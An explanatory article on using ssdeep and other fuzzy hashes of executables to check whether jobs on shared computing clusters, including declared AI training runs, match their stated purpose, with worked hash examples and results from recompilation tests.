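# Fuzzy hashes of executables as a check on declared AI training jobs

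## Jobs, programs and declared purposes on a shared cluster

A fuzzy hash is a short fingerprint of a file that stays similar when the file changes slightly. Security analysts use fuzzy hashes to spot new variants of known malware. In *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024) applied them to the scientific programs on a university supercomputer (HPC stands for high-performance computing). The same method might help with the newer problem of checking whether a job is really the AI training run its owner declared.

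A cluster consists of many linked computers, called nodes, that many users share. A university, a national laboratory or a cloud company may own it. Computing time is scarce, so a research centre usually grants each project an allocation, which is a quantity of computing time for a declared purpose such as modelling the spread of malaria. There may be no check that what the project later runs matches that purpose.

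### From a job script to running processes

Users hand their work to a scheduler, a program that decides which job runs where and when. A common one is Slurm. The user writes a short job script, for example:

```
#!/bin/bash
#SBATCH --job-name=my_job
#SBATCH --account=malaria_model
#SBATCH --nodes=4
#SBATCH --time=12:00:00
module load GCC
srun ./a.out input.txt
```

The lines that begin with `#SBATCH` name the job and the project whose allocation it will use, and request four nodes for up to twelve hours. Slurm queues the job, reserves four nodes when its turn comes, and starts the script on the first of them. The `module load` line makes centrally installed software available, here the GCC compiler and its libraries. Then `srun` starts copies of the program `a.out` across the four nodes, but nothing in the script describes what `a.out` computes. Each running copy is a process, and the processes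 exchange data over the network until the work is done or the time runs out.

A job can start many processes, most of them routine. In *SIREN*, Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues (2025) recorded what twelve volunteers ran over about three months on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. The volunteers' 13,448 jobs started some 2.3 million processes, nearly all of them system utilities such as `mkdir` and `rm`, which create directories and delete files. Only 9,042 processes ran a program from a user's own directory, and anyone who wants to know what a job is for has to find these first.

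Slurm's records show the user, the project, the job name, the nodes and the running time. A site may also log the program's file name, the loaded modules and some coarse figures for processor and memory use. According to Jakobsche and colleagues, operators generally have no specific information about the applications beyond job names and file names, and the user chooses both. People copy job names such as `my_job` from one script to the next. Compilers on Unix-like systems write their output to `a.out` when the user gives no other name, so two files called `a.out` may be completely different programs. For a program written in Python, the file name is that of the Python interpreter, whatever script it is running.

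A process name can also be deliberately misleading. In *Malware incident*, a log entry from a physics laboratory's server, Pooyan (2024) describes a cryptocurrency miner that ran under the name `kswapd0` and hogged the machine for about two days. Linux has a routine memory-management process of the same name, so Pooyan began by adjusting the memory settings.

Loaded modules are a slightly better clue, but some load by default, others load because another module needs them, and users paste old `module load` lines into new scripts. A program the user compiled at home may need no module at all. Resource use is harder to fake than a name, but the same program can use resources differently on different inputs or when other jobs crowd the network. Jakobsche and Ciorba give this as a reason to examine the program file itself.

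### How source code becomes an executable

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, C++ or Fortran. A compiler translates each source file into machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out directly. The user can set an optimisation level. At the lowest level, the compiler translates more or less line by line. At higher levels, it makes the program faster by copying small functions into the places that call them, unrolling loops and reordering instructions. The same source therefore produces quite different bytes at different levels, and the bytes also differ between compilers and between versions of the same compiler.

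A second program, the linker, joins the pieces into one executable, a file of machine code that the computer runs directly. Most programs also use libraries, which are collections of functions for tasks such as linear algebra or reading data files. In static linking, the linker copies the needed library code into the executable, which therefore contains a good deal of code written by other people. In dynamic linking, it adds only a reference to a shared library, which the operating system loads when the program starts, so the program's behaviour depends partly on files elsewhere on the system.

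Besides instructions, the executable contains readable text. The symbol table lists the names of functions and variables. Slides by Jakobsche and Ciorba show typical entries such as `main`, `_start` and `_Z14print_progressiRi`, which is a C++ function called `print_progress` with its argument types encoded in the name. Printable strings are runs of readable characters anywhere in the file. They include error messages, the names of shared libraries and, usually, a line that identifies the compiler. Programmers seldom rename functions when they fix a bug, and changing the compiler leaves most names the same, but the machine code may change almost entirely.

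The symbol table is also easy to remove, and the program runs the same without it. Removing it, which programmers call stripping, shrinks the file by 10 to 50 per cent, according to Jakobsche and Ciorba, and makes it harder to work out how the program functions. Vendors of proprietary software strip their executables for that second reason, so a missing symbol table is poor evidence of bad intent.

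### Exact and fuzzy fingerprints

The obvious way to recognise a file is by its cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, normally written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with that hash. SHA-256 scrambles its input so thoroughly that flipping one bit of the file flips about half the bits of the hash, which cryptographers call the avalanche effect. Comparing two hashes therefore shows whether the files are identical, but not how much they differ.

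On a cluster, exact matching often works because users often run the same executable repeatedly on new data. It fails once the program is recompiled or updated. Jakobsche and Ciorba took two versions of OpenMalaria, a simulator of malaria epidemics, and computed SHA-256 hashes of the symbols alone, which are the most stable part of the file. The hashes begin `b33e2f1a` and `96b56402`, and comparing them does not reveal that the two programs are closely related.

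The weakness showed up in May 2020, when intruders were moving through British research clusters. One centre sent others the hashes of two files the intruders had left behind, but warned that the hashes might not match elsewhere because the intruders may have recompiled the files on each machine. Davenport, who commanded the response at the University of Bath, recalls in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026) telling the team to forget the checksums. One of the files was called `.fonts` and ran with administrator's powers, and no legitimate user had a reason to have such a file. In this case the name was a better clue than the hash, but only because the intruders had picked an odd one.

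Unlike a cryptographic hash, a fuzzy hash fingerprints a file piece by piece, so a local change alters only part of the result. Comparing two fuzzy hashes therefore gives a score for how similar the files are, not just whether they are identical.

### Why operators check purpose

Much of the concern is about cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform vast numbers of otherwise useless calculations for a chance to earn digital coins. Research clusters have plenty of hardware and electricity, and mining is most profitable when someone else pays for them.

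In February 2014 Harvard found someone mining Dogecoin, a Bitcoin derivative, on its Odyssey cluster. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for 'Dogecoin' Mining Operation* quotes the email in which the head of research computing permanently banned the person and reminded everyone that the machines could not be used for "any non-research related activity". The miner was a member of the university with a working account. One biologist who invested in the coin guessed that the mining could have earned hundreds of dollars, perhaps thousands.

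The Russian case also involved insiders. A court convicted three employees of the nuclear weapons centre in Sarov of mining cryptocurrency. By the court's account, as reported in Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* (2019), the men used idle work computers on the institute's local network. Morris (2018) had instead reported the arrest of scientists for mining on the centre's supercomputer, and the story is usually told that way. The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019) puts the damage at $17,700, mostly from night-time mining between May and September 2017.

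The May 2020 attacks on academic data centres across Europe are less well understood than headlines at the time suggested. The security team of EGI, a federation of research computing centres, warned that a group was using stolen login credentials to move between the centres and mine cryptocurrency. SecurityWeek listed systems at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany among the targets. However, EGI (2020) reported mining malware only "in some instances". Edinburgh, which had taken its national supercomputer ARCHER offline, said reports of mining there were incorrect, as The Block noted in an amended version of its story, *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Davenport suspects that the mining may have been camouflage for something else. It seems safe to say that some machines were used for mining, but the intruders' motive remains unclear.

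A better-documented recent case appears in CERN's *Computer Security* (2025), a column by the security office of the European particle-physics laboratory. Intruders took over dozens of servers at one site of the worldwide grid that processes the laboratory's data, and mined cryptocurrency there for months before anyone detected them in October 2024. CERN estimated the damage to the site at 30 to 40 person-months of work and a tenth of its investment in computing. The newest case involves a man whom Canada extradited to the United States in October 2026, and the allegations are still untested. *Officials extradite Canadian man to US for alleged cryptomining spree* (Kapko, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse him and another Canadian of hacking at least four American universities between 2016 and 2019 and using at least one supercomputer to mine. *Canadian extradited to US for allegedly hacking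 schools* (Greig, 2026) puts the alleged peak at ten computers, so the scale was small.

The account used at Harvard was genuine, and the intruders in 2020 logged in with real users' keys. A check on who was logging in would have passed them all, which is the case for checking what runs. Jakobsche and Ciorba propose comparing each program with those that the user's group normally runs, those that normally run under the same allocation, and a list of software that doesn't belong on the system. A sudden change might mean a deviation from the declared purpose or a stolen password, but it might also mean that a doctoral student has found a better program. A fingerprint can't show which explanation is right.

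### Training runs, and how to score a check on them

AI governance raises the same question about training runs. Laws and proposals that attach duties to large runs presuppose that somebody can tell such a run from other work on the same chips. A developer could declare a training run as something else, or declare a small run and carry out a large one, and the company that rents out the chips may by default see no more than the operator of a university cluster. But the Dogecoin miner stood to gain a few thousand dollars at best, while a developer hiding a large training run could afford to spend far more on the disguise.

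Training a model means running it on examples and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. Inference means using the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to answer a question or produce an image. Both consist largely of matrix multiplication, often on the same hardware and through the same software libraries, so telling them apart takes some work.

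Any method for doing so will make mistakes of two kinds, and researchers report them separately. Suppose a cluster runs 100 jobs, of which 20 are training runs. A checker flags 25 jobs as training and is right about 15 of them. Its precision, the share of flagged jobs that really are training, is 15/25, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of real training runs that it catches, is 15/20, or 0.75. The F1 score combines the two in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

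F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

Accuracy alone makes this checker look better than it is. It labels 85 of the 100 jobs correctly, but a checker that never flagged anything would get 80 right. Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the use, since staff end up questioning honest users when precision is low and miss undeclared runs when recall is low. When a method sorts programs into many classes, researchers often report macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a program with two samples counts as much as one with three hundred. Micro F1 gives every sample equal weight.

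### Which program, what activity, and whether it matches the declaration

"Checking a job" can mean answering any of three questions, and the evidence for one may be worth little for another.

An executable's hashes, symbols and strings provide much of the evidence needed to identify the program. A good match can show that a file called `a.out` is a version of OpenMalaria. For a Python job, the same evidence may show only that the program is the Python interpreter.

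One program can do different things depending on its input. The same AI library, unchanged, can train a model and later run it. The useful evidence of what a job is doing now is telemetry, meaning measurements taken while the job runs, such as power draw, memory use and network traffic.

Checking whether a job matches its declared purpose requires the declaration as well as evidence from the machine, and the declaration has to be specific enough for that evidence to contradict it. A malaria project that runs OpenMalaria for a paying client outside the project is using the right program for the right activity, but it still breaks the terms of its allocation. Cryptocurrency mining also stands out less than it once did. *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* (Uko, 2026) describes Pearl, a cryptocurrency whose miners do random matrix arithmetic on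 graphics processors. The protocol does not check whether the matrices come from any real training or inference, so an operator who knows only that a job is multiplying large matrices at full power cannot rule out mining.

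## ssdeep: how a context-triggered fuzzy hash is computed and compared

Jakobsche and Ciorba took their fuzzy hashes from ssdeep, a free program that Jesse Kornblum, a computer forensics engineer, released in 2006. ssdeep uses context-triggered piecewise hashing (CTPH), which cuts a file wherever its content meets a certain condition, hashes each piece, and records one character per piece. These characters form the file's signature, which is never much longer than a hundred characters, however large the file. ssdeep compares two signatures and returns a similarity score from 0 to 100.

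Alternatives such as sdhash, TLSH and MRSHv2 came later. According to ssdeep's own project page, better fuzzy hashes exist, but ssdeep is still used because it is fast and a de facto standard. The latest version, 2.14.1, was released in November 2017.

### Why fixed blocks fail

The obvious way to hash a file in pieces is to cut it at regular intervals. Nicholas Harbour's disk-copying program dcfldd (2002) does this, by default hashing every 512 bytes separately. Kornblum (2006) explains in *Identifying almost identical files using context triggered piecewise hashing* that the aim was to contain copying errors, since one bad block changes only one hash.

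That works as long as bytes change in place. It fails when somebody inserts one. Take the text `Hello, World!` followed by a newline, written `\n`, which makes 14 bytes. Cut it into blocks of four, then put a single `>` in front, as an email program does when it quotes a message, and cut again:

```
Hell | o, W | orld | !\n
>Hel | lo,  | Worl | d!\n
```

All 14 original bytes are still there in the same order, but no block matches its counterpart, so every hash changes. Baier and Breitinger's *Security Aspects of Piecewise Hashing in Computer Forensics* calls the missing property alignment robustness. It matters a lot for executables, because one added instruction or a longer error message near the front can shift everything after it.

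Andrew Tridgell had met the same difficulty in the 1990s while writing rsync, a program that updates a file over a slow connection by sending only what has changed. The receiving computer cuts its old copy into fixed-size blocks and sends a checksum for each. The sending computer then looks for those blocks at every offset in the new copy, so it can still find them if an insertion has shifted them. To make this search fast, Tridgell (1998) used a rolling checksum, which can be updated for the next offset by subtracting the byte that leaves the block and adding the one that enters.

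However, the search needs the whole of one file, and a database of fingerprints contains no files. Tridgell (2002) therefore used the rolling checksum to determine where to cut each message in spamsum, a program that recognises variants of known junk mail. Kornblum saw that the method would work on any file, and says in his paper that he did not invent the algorithm.

### Cutting and hashing

ssdeep reads a file one byte at a time and keeps a rolling hash of the last seven bytes. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and the rolling hash r is the sum of three quantities:

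- h1, the sum of the seven bytes;
- h2, a weighted sum, in which the newest byte counts seven times, the one before it six times, and so on down to once for the oldest;
- h3, which the program updates by multiplying the old value by 32 and combining the result with the new byte by XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ.

ssdeep keeps only the lowest 32 bits of h3. Multiplying by 32 pushes a byte's contribution five bits to the left, so after seven steps it has moved 35 bits and dropped off the end. Nothing earlier than the last seven bytes affects r.

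The program cuts the file after the current byte whenever

r mod b = b − 1,

where "mod" means the remainder after division and b is the block size. If the values of r are spread evenly, this happens on average once every b bytes. Despite its name, then, the block size sets only the average length of a piece. Because seven bytes decide each cut, an insertion can disturb the cuts only in its immediate neighbourhood. Once the window has moved past the new material, r takes the same values as before and the cuts fall in the same places.

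Meanwhile, ssdeep computes a second hash, which covers everything since the last cut. It uses a version of FNV, a fast, non-cryptographic hash function. For each byte, FNV multiplies its running value by a fixed prime and XORs the result with the byte. At a cut, ssdeep writes the lowest six bits of this hash as one of 64 characters: `A` to `Z`, `a` to `z`, `0` to `9`, `+` and `/`. It then resets the hash for the next piece.

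The higher bits in this calculation never influence the lower ones, so six bits are enough throughout. The piece hash p starts at 39, and each byte c changes it to

p = (19 × p mod 64) XOR (c mod 64).

Tridgell, Grohne and OI (2017), in *ssdeep*, the source code of the current release, do this with a lookup table.

At the same time, ssdeep builds a second string with block size 2b. Every cut at 2b is also a cut at b, because a number that leaves remainder 2b − 1 when divided by 2b leaves b − 1 when divided by b. The second string therefore divides the file into larger pieces and is about half as long. The complete signature consists of b, the first string and the second string, separated by colons.

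### A signature worked out by hand

The Docs.rs documentation for *ffuzzy*, an ssdeep-compatible library, gives the signature of `Hello, World!\n` as `3:aaX8v:aV`. The text is short enough to check the signature by hand.

The block size is 3, so a cut needs a remainder of 2. The first three letters are the bytes 72, 101 and 108. After `H`, r is 648, which leaves no remainder, and after `e` it is 3,717, which leaves none either. After the first `l`:

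h1 = 72 + 101 + 108 = 281

h2 = 7 × 108 + 6 × 101 + 5 × 72 = 1,722

h3 = 77,004

r = 281 + 1,722 + 77,004 = 79,007 = 3 × 26,335 + 2

The remainder is 2, so the first piece is `Hel`. Its piece hash runs from 39 to 45, 50 and finally 26. Counting `A` as 0, number 26 is `a`, the first character of the published signature. Continuing in the same way gives the rest:

| Piece | r mod 3 at its last byte | Piece hash | Character |
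|---|---|---|---|
| `Hel` | 2 | 26 | `a` |
| `lo, Wo` | 2 | 26 | `a` |
| `r` | 2 | 23 | `X` |
| `ld!` | 2 | 60 | `8` |
| `\n` | 0 (end of file) | 47 | `v` |

The first two pieces have little in common but get the same character, which happens once in 64 times. For the second string, the block size is 6, so a cut needs a remainder of 5. Only 79,007 leaves that remainder. The first piece is again `Hel`, the rest forms a second piece with the hash 21, and the resulting string is `aV`.

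When the `>` is put in front again, it stays in the seven-byte window while the program reads `Hello,` and leaves at the space. From there on r is the same as before, so the later cuts don't move. The first cut could have moved, but it stays at the first `l`, where r is now 1,979,861 and still leaves the remainder 2. The first piece becomes `>Hel`, with the hash 38, and the signature becomes `3:maX8v:mV`. The insertion changes one character in each string, rather than everything as it did with fixed blocks.

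### Block size and what one character covers

A block size of 3 would give a large file a signature millions of characters long. ssdeep aims for 64 characters, so its source code starts with b = 3 and doubles it until 64 × b is at least the length of the file in bytes. The formula printed in Kornblum's paper rounds down instead and gives a value half as large. *Performance Issues About Context-Triggered Piecewise Hashing* (Breitinger and Baier, 2012) points out this mismatch and includes an example showing that the program rounds up. The signature of a file of 24,000 random bytes begins with 384, which is the block size given by rounding up, since 64 × 384 is 24,576. The printed formula gives 192.

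A file may produce fewer cuts than expected, for instance because it contains long stretches of zeros, which never trigger a cut. If the first string has fewer than 32 cuts, ssdeep halves the block size b to cut the file more finely and uses the resulting string instead. Breitinger and Baier cite a test on 1,575 files from Linux and Windows systems in which this happened 38 per cent of the time. Early versions reread the file after each halving, but the current version tracks several block sizes at once and reads the file only once. If there are too many cuts, the last character of the string represents the rest of the file.

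For an executable of 10 MB, taken as 10,000,000 bytes, the doubling stops at

b = 3 × 2^16 = 196,608,

because 64 × 196,608 is about 12.6 million, while half of that is too small. The program should then find about 51 cuts. If it finds fewer than 32, b drops to 98,304. One character in the first string therefore stands for roughly 100,000 to 200,000 bytes of program.

| File size | Starting b | Expected cuts |
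|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 24,576 | 41 |
| 10 MB | 196,608 | 51 |
| 100 MB | 1,572,864 | 64 |
| 1 GB | 25,165,824 | 40 |

Giving ssdeep something smaller than the whole executable helps. Jakobsche and Ciorba ran it on the names in the symbol tables of their two OpenMalaria versions and got signatures with a block size of 1,536, so each character covers about 1,500 bytes of text. The two signatures score 79, although SHA-256 had shown no relation.

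### Comparing two signatures

ssdeep can compare two strings only if they were computed with the same block size. Each signature holds one string for block size b and one for 2b, so ssdeep can compare two files whose block sizes are equal or differ by a factor of two. Tridgell added the second string because a small change in a file's length can change its block size, and without that string ssdeep could not compare two almost identical files whose block sizes differed.

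ssdeep next shortens any run of more than three identical characters to three. Such runs come from repetitive content and would inflate the score. It then checks whether the two strings share at least seven consecutive characters, and if they don't, the score is 0. Tridgell's comment in the spamsum code is that this greatly reduces false matches among low scores while costing almost nothing in spam caught.

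Only then does the program compute the edit distance e, a measure of how much editing turns one string into the other. With l1 and l2 for the lengths of the strings, the score is

M = 100 − 100e / (l1 + l2).

Kornblum's formula also contains the target length, but it cancels out at the default of 64. When the two block sizes are equal, ssdeep scores both pairs of strings and keeps the higher score.

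The ffuzzy documentation includes a pair of signatures with a known score. After the shortening of runs, their first strings are

```
+ySwl5P+C5IxJ845HYV5sxOH/cccei
+yUwldx+C5IxJ845HYV5sxOH/cccex
```

Each string has 30 characters, and the two differ in four places. They share a long stretch in the middle, which satisfies the seven-character rule. ssdeep counts each changed character as 2, so e is 8 and M is 100 − 800/60, or 86.7. The published score is 88 because the program works in whole numbers and drops the fraction twice. It rounds 8 × 64 / 60 down to 8, then 100 × 8 / 64 down to 12, and subtracts 12 from 100. The second strings score 79, so ssdeep reports the higher score, 88.

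For very small files, where b is below 48, the score is capped at b/3 times the length of the shorter string, because a few matching characters then represent only a few matching bytes. Lib.rs, a catalogue of software libraries, lists a pair of signatures with a block size of 3 that scores 22 instead of the 88 it would score without the cap. Executables are far too large for the cap to matter, but it may affect a short Python script.

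Comparing two signatures is quick, but an operator has to repeat the comparison for every known signature, whereas checking an exact hash takes one index look-up. An ssdeep signature also takes longer to compute than an exact hash. On Kornblum's computer in 2006, ssdeep took 669 milliseconds to process 10 MB and SHA-256 took 184.

### Which edit distance?

The weight of 2 for a changed character contradicts most published descriptions of ssdeep. Kornblum's paper gives weights of 1 for an insertion or a deletion, 3 for a changed character and 5 for a swap of two neighbouring characters. The cluster papers instead describe the Damerau–Levenshtein distance, which gives each of the four operations a weight of 1. Jakobsche and Ciorba print its recursive formula, and Jakobsche and colleagues repeat the description in the LUMI study.

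Kornblum's weights of 3 for changing a character and 5 for swapping two neighbouring characters are in the program but have no effect. An edit distance is the smallest total weight of the edits that turn one string into the other. Deleting a character and inserting the right one has a total weight of 2, so the weight of 3 is never used. A swap also needs only 2, by deleting a character and inserting it again on the other side of its neighbour. Kornblum's paper is also inconsistent on this point, since a later passage gives two signatures that differ in one character an edit distance of 1.

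The older routine came from trn, a program for reading internet newsgroups. The NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, publishes a Java translation of it, which uses weights of 1 for an insertion, 1 for a deletion, 3 for a replacement and 5 for a swap, and takes the minimum at each step. According to Debian's copy of the project's *ChangeLog*, Kornblum replaced the routine on 20 October 2014 with code under an explicit open licence. The new version, *Modified levenshtein distance calculation* (kikairoya and Kornblum, 2014), adds 1 for an insertion or deletion and 2 for a replacement, and has no swap operation. Its built-in tests check for a distance of 2 between `Hello world` and `Hello owrld`, and also 2 for a changed letter. The 2017 release computes the same distance with a faster routine.

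The three accounts give different scores for the example above. With four changed characters, Damerau–Levenshtein gives e = 4 and a score of 94. Kornblum's weights, taken literally, give e = 12 and a score of 82. Only a weight of 2 per changed character gives the published score of 88. Both cluster teams used the ssdeep software, so their scores should be correct even though they describe the scoring incorrectly.

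Since only insertions and deletions count in the end, the formula has a simpler form. Let L be the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in both strings in the same order, with or without gaps. Everything else has to be deleted from one string or inserted from the other, so e = l1 + l2 − 2L, and

M = 200L / (l1 + l2).

The score is thus the percentage of characters in the two strings that can be lined up. For OpenMalaria, a score of 79 means that about four fifths of the characters line up. For files of ordinary size, any score other than 0 is at least 11, because two strings that pass the seven-character test have an L of at least 7 and neither is longer than 64, so M is at least 1,400/128.

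### What a score of 100 proves

Identical files always score 100, because nothing in the procedure is random. Different files can also score 100. For example, `Hello, World!\n` and `Hello, Worlda\n` have the same signature, `3:aaX8v:aV`. The exclamation mark is byte 33 and the letter `a` is byte 97. The piece hash ignores this difference of 64, and in this text the change doesn't move a cut.

Kornblum puts the chance that an edited piece keeps its character at one in 64, provided the cuts stay where they are. For a single replaced byte, the exact chance is slightly lower, at one in 85. Of the 255 other values the byte can take, three share the original's lowest six bits and leave the character unchanged. The other 252 always change it, because the later steps of the piece hash never turn two different values into the same one.

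A score of 100 doesn't require identical signatures. ssdeep shortens long runs of a repeated character before it compares strings, so strings that differ only in the length of such a run count as equal. One matching pair of strings is enough, because the program keeps the higher score. If the combined length of two strings is above 64, rounding also hides a single extra character in one of them. One of the two cluster papers describes inputs that score 100 as "identical", and the other, more accurately, as "effectively identical". Only an exact hash can settle whether two files are the same, and Kornblum advises computing one first in any case.

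Scores between 11 and 99 are hard to get by accident. If the characters were random, two signatures would share seven in a row less than once in a billion comparisons. A positive score is therefore good evidence that two files have a substantial run of bytes in common, but they may be different programs that contain the same library. The score is not the percentage of the file that matches, because the formula divides by the length of both signatures. Kornblum cut the first 120,000 bytes from a picture of 313,478 bytes and compared the fragment with the original. The score was 54, even though every byte of the fragment was in the original.

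### What a score of 0 proves

A score of 0 is very weak evidence that two files are unrelated. The documentation in DragonFly BSD's *ssdeep 2.14.1* (2017) says only that the signatures did not match, which can happen in several ways between closely related files. For example, `Hello, World!\n` scores 0 against the same text with `>` in front, because both signatures are too short to share the seven-character substring a match requires.

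A difference in file size alone can make ssdeep return 0. A 10 MB executable has a block size of 196,608, and a 50 MB one normally has a block size of 786,432. Because the second is four times the first, ssdeep returns 0 without comparing any characters of the two hashes. Static linking can make two builds of the same source differ in size by about that much.

For large programs, the main danger is the seven-character rule. In a 10 MB executable, seven characters stand for about 1.4 MB, so a stretch of roughly that length must survive without any change that shows in the hash for the score to be above 0. The score therefore depends more on where the changes fall than on how many there are. Replacing one million consecutive bytes changes about six of the 52 characters and leaves the score near 88. But changing just seven bytes, one in every seventh piece, leaves no run of seven characters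 intact in either string, so the score is 0 even though 9,999,993 of the ten million bytes are the same.

Changes to source code tend to produce differences scattered across the executable. Machine code is full of addresses and distances to other parts of the program, so when a programmer adds one function, the compiler and linker may have to adjust these values throughout the file.

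## Tests of fuzzy hashes on recompiled and updated programs

An operator's list of known signatures is useful only if it still works after a user recompiles a program or installs the next version. Security researchers have tested this more than researchers in scientific computing have, mostly on system utilities, desktop software and malware. Most of the tests compare ssdeep with sdhash, TLSH and MRSHv2, and ssdeep usually performs worst.

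### The rivals: sdhash, TLSH and MRSHv2

sdhash, which Vassil Roussev published in 2010, looks for unusual sequences of 64 bytes. It passes over sequences that occur in many files, such as standard headers and runs of zeros, and stores the rest in Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. Adding an item sets a few of them to 1, at positions that depend on the item's hash. Two filters that hold many of the same items therefore have many of the same bits set, and comparing them gives an estimate of how much the files share. Each filter covers about 10 kB of the file. sdhash compares every filter of one file with every filter of the other, so it can find a piece of one file inside another, and it returns a score from 0 to 100.

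TLSH (2013) counts short byte sequences regardless of their position in the file. It slides a five-byte window along the file, and each combination of three bytes from the window adds to the count in one of 128 buckets. The digest uses two bits per bucket to record which quarter the bucket falls in when all the buckets are ranked by count, and it also encodes the file's length. The TLSH distance between two files is 0 if they are identical and has no upper limit. Researchers usually convert a distance d to a similarity score by taking (300 − d)/3, or 0 if that is negative.

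MRSHv2 (2012) is a CTPH program like ssdeep, but its pieces average 320 bytes whatever the size of the file. It splits a 10 MB executable into about 31,000 pieces, while ssdeep makes about 50. MRSHv2 stores the pieces in Bloom filters, so its digest grows with the file.

ssdeep, sdhash and TLSH remain the most common fuzzy hashes, according to *Half-Moon Cookie* (2026), and VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, uses all three.

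### Recompiling ten programs

The most careful of these tests is by Pagani, Dell’Amico and Balzarotti (2018), in *Beyond Precision and Recall*. They wanted to explain each result, so they used few programs. Five were small utilities (`base64`, `cp`, `ls`, `sort` and `tail`) of 32 to 156 kB, and five were larger programs (`httpd`, `openssl`, `sqlite3`, `ssh` and `wireshark`) of 528 kB to 7.9 MB. They compiled four versions of each at five of GCC's optimisation levels. `-O0` switches optimisation off, `-O1` to `-O3` add progressively more, and `-Os` aims for a small file. For each hash they set a threshold at which no two different programs matched.

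On the small programs, neither ssdeep nor MRSHv2 could reliably link one optimisation level to another, but neither gave a positive score to two different programs. sdhash's scores were mostly below 10, but with a threshold of 4 it recognised some of the utilities at every level. TLSH did poorly when the researchers allowed no false matches. When they let it match 1, 5 or 10 per cent of unrelated pairs, it linked the `-O1`, `-O2`, `-O3` and `-Os` builds to one another, but not to `-O0`. The step from `-O0` to `-O1` is the biggest because `-O1` already switches on more than 50 optimisations.

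sdhash separated the large programs perfectly, scoring every pair of builds of the same program above 0 and every pair of different programs at 0. But it mostly recognised data. When Pagani and colleagues compared the `.text` section alone, which holds an executable's instructions, only `openssl` still matched, and it contains many hand-written assembly routines that a compiler has to leave as they are. Messages, tables and constants survive recompilation much better than code, which is also an argument for hashing symbol names instead of raw bytes.

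The team then built the large programs with GCC 5, GCC 6, Clang 3.8 and Intel's compiler at all five optimisation levels, producing 100 files. The hashes did somewhat better than when only the optimisation level varied, though ssdeep was again the worst. The other three each matched 96 per cent of the builds between GCC 5 and GCC 6, failing only on `sqlite3`, whose source is a single file of 136,000 lines, which lets the compiler rearrange more of the code.

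The thresholds are a weak point of these tests because the researchers set them on the same few programs that they then scored. An operator with thousands of programs on file would probably have to use higher thresholds or accept some false matches.

Finding a known library inside a statically linked program was even harder. The team compared 647 object files, the compiled pieces of five libraries, with programs that contained them. ssdeep scored 0 every time, and sdhash, the best of the four, found 12.8 per cent. One reason is that the object files averaged less than 13 kB, while the programs were over 1 MB. Another is that the linker fills in addresses that the compiler left open, which changes about a tenth of an object file's bytes. On average, sdhash scored the filled-in pieces at 53 against the finished program but only 14 against the original object files.

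### How two extra instructions can bring a score to zero

To see what small changes do, Pagani and colleagues took the `ssh` client, a program of more than 150,000 instructions, and inserted NOPs, instructions that do nothing, at random places. In some runs, two NOPs were enough to bring a CTPH score down to 0. The team traced the cause through the file:

1. GCC on Linux starts each function at an address divisible by 16 and fills the gaps with padding. Suppose a function takes up 4,095 bytes, which leaves one byte of padding. Two NOPs of one byte each make it 4,097 bytes long, so the next function starts 16 bytes later than before, and the functions behind it move too. With two bytes of padding to spare, nothing would have moved.
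2. A call from one function to another contains the distance between them. Wherever one end has moved and the other has not, the distance changes.
3. The `.text` section now ends later. If the padding behind it cannot absorb the growth, the next section, `.rodata`, moves as well. It holds the program's constants and messages.
4. Instructions all over the program refer to those constants, and each of these references changes. So do the jump tables in `.rodata`, which contain distances to places in the code, and the pointers in `.data`, which lead back to `.rodata`.

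The two NOPs changed eight sections of the file. As a check, the researchers told the linker to leave more room between `.text` and `.rodata`. The same two NOPs then changed much less of the file, and all four hashes matched the two files.

Changes spread this widely are the worst case for ssdeep, which needs seven unchanged pieces in a row. Swapping ten instructions at random left over 99.99 per cent of the program unchanged but lowered ssdeep's average score to 0 and sdhash's to 38. TLSH still gave high scores after 10,000 NOPs were inserted, because new addresses hardly affect how often each short sequence occurs. Small growth has less effect on Windows programs, because their sections start at multiples of 512 bytes in the file and the padding often absorbs it, but nearly all research clusters run Linux.

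Changing two bytes of an executable may be enough to lower its ssdeep score significantly, depending on where they are. Yet the belief that ssdeep tolerates small edits persists. Thein, Pitropakis and colleagues (2025) write in *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* that an attacker must alter large portions of a file before the score drops significantly.

### One-line changes to the source

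Programmers don't normally insert NOPs, so the 2018 study also covers ordinary edits to the `ssh` client's source code, none of which added or removed a line. The table gives the lowest and highest score for each kind of edit, with TLSH scores converted to the 0–100 scale.

| Edit | ssdeep | MRSHv2 | sdhash | TLSH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different comparison, such as `<` to `<=` | 0–100 | 21–100 | 22–100 | 99–100 |
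| Extra condition | 0–100 | 22–99 | 37–100 | 96–99 |
| Different constant | 0–97 | 28–99 | 35–100 | 97–99 |

The ranges are wide because the effect of an edit on the file depends on the compiler. Changing `<` to `<=` may alter a single byte, or it may let the compiler determine that the program can never reach some branch. The compiler then removes the branch, and everything after it moves. In those cases ssdeep always scored 0. Even changing a constant can change the length of the code, because compilers use a different instruction to set a value to zero than to set it to another number.

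Changing only the text stored in a program can also lower its similarity scores. The team changed the address of the control server in Mirai, a piece of Linux malware whose source is public. With one new address, MRSHv2 scored 97 and sdhash 98. With another, eleven characters longer than the original, the scores fell to 44 and 72 because the text no longer fitted into the padding and shifted the C library's data. ssdeep scored 0 in both tests and in the six others on Mirai and a Windows program called Grum. TLSH never scored below 84. In a scientific program, a longer error message could have the same effect as the longer address.

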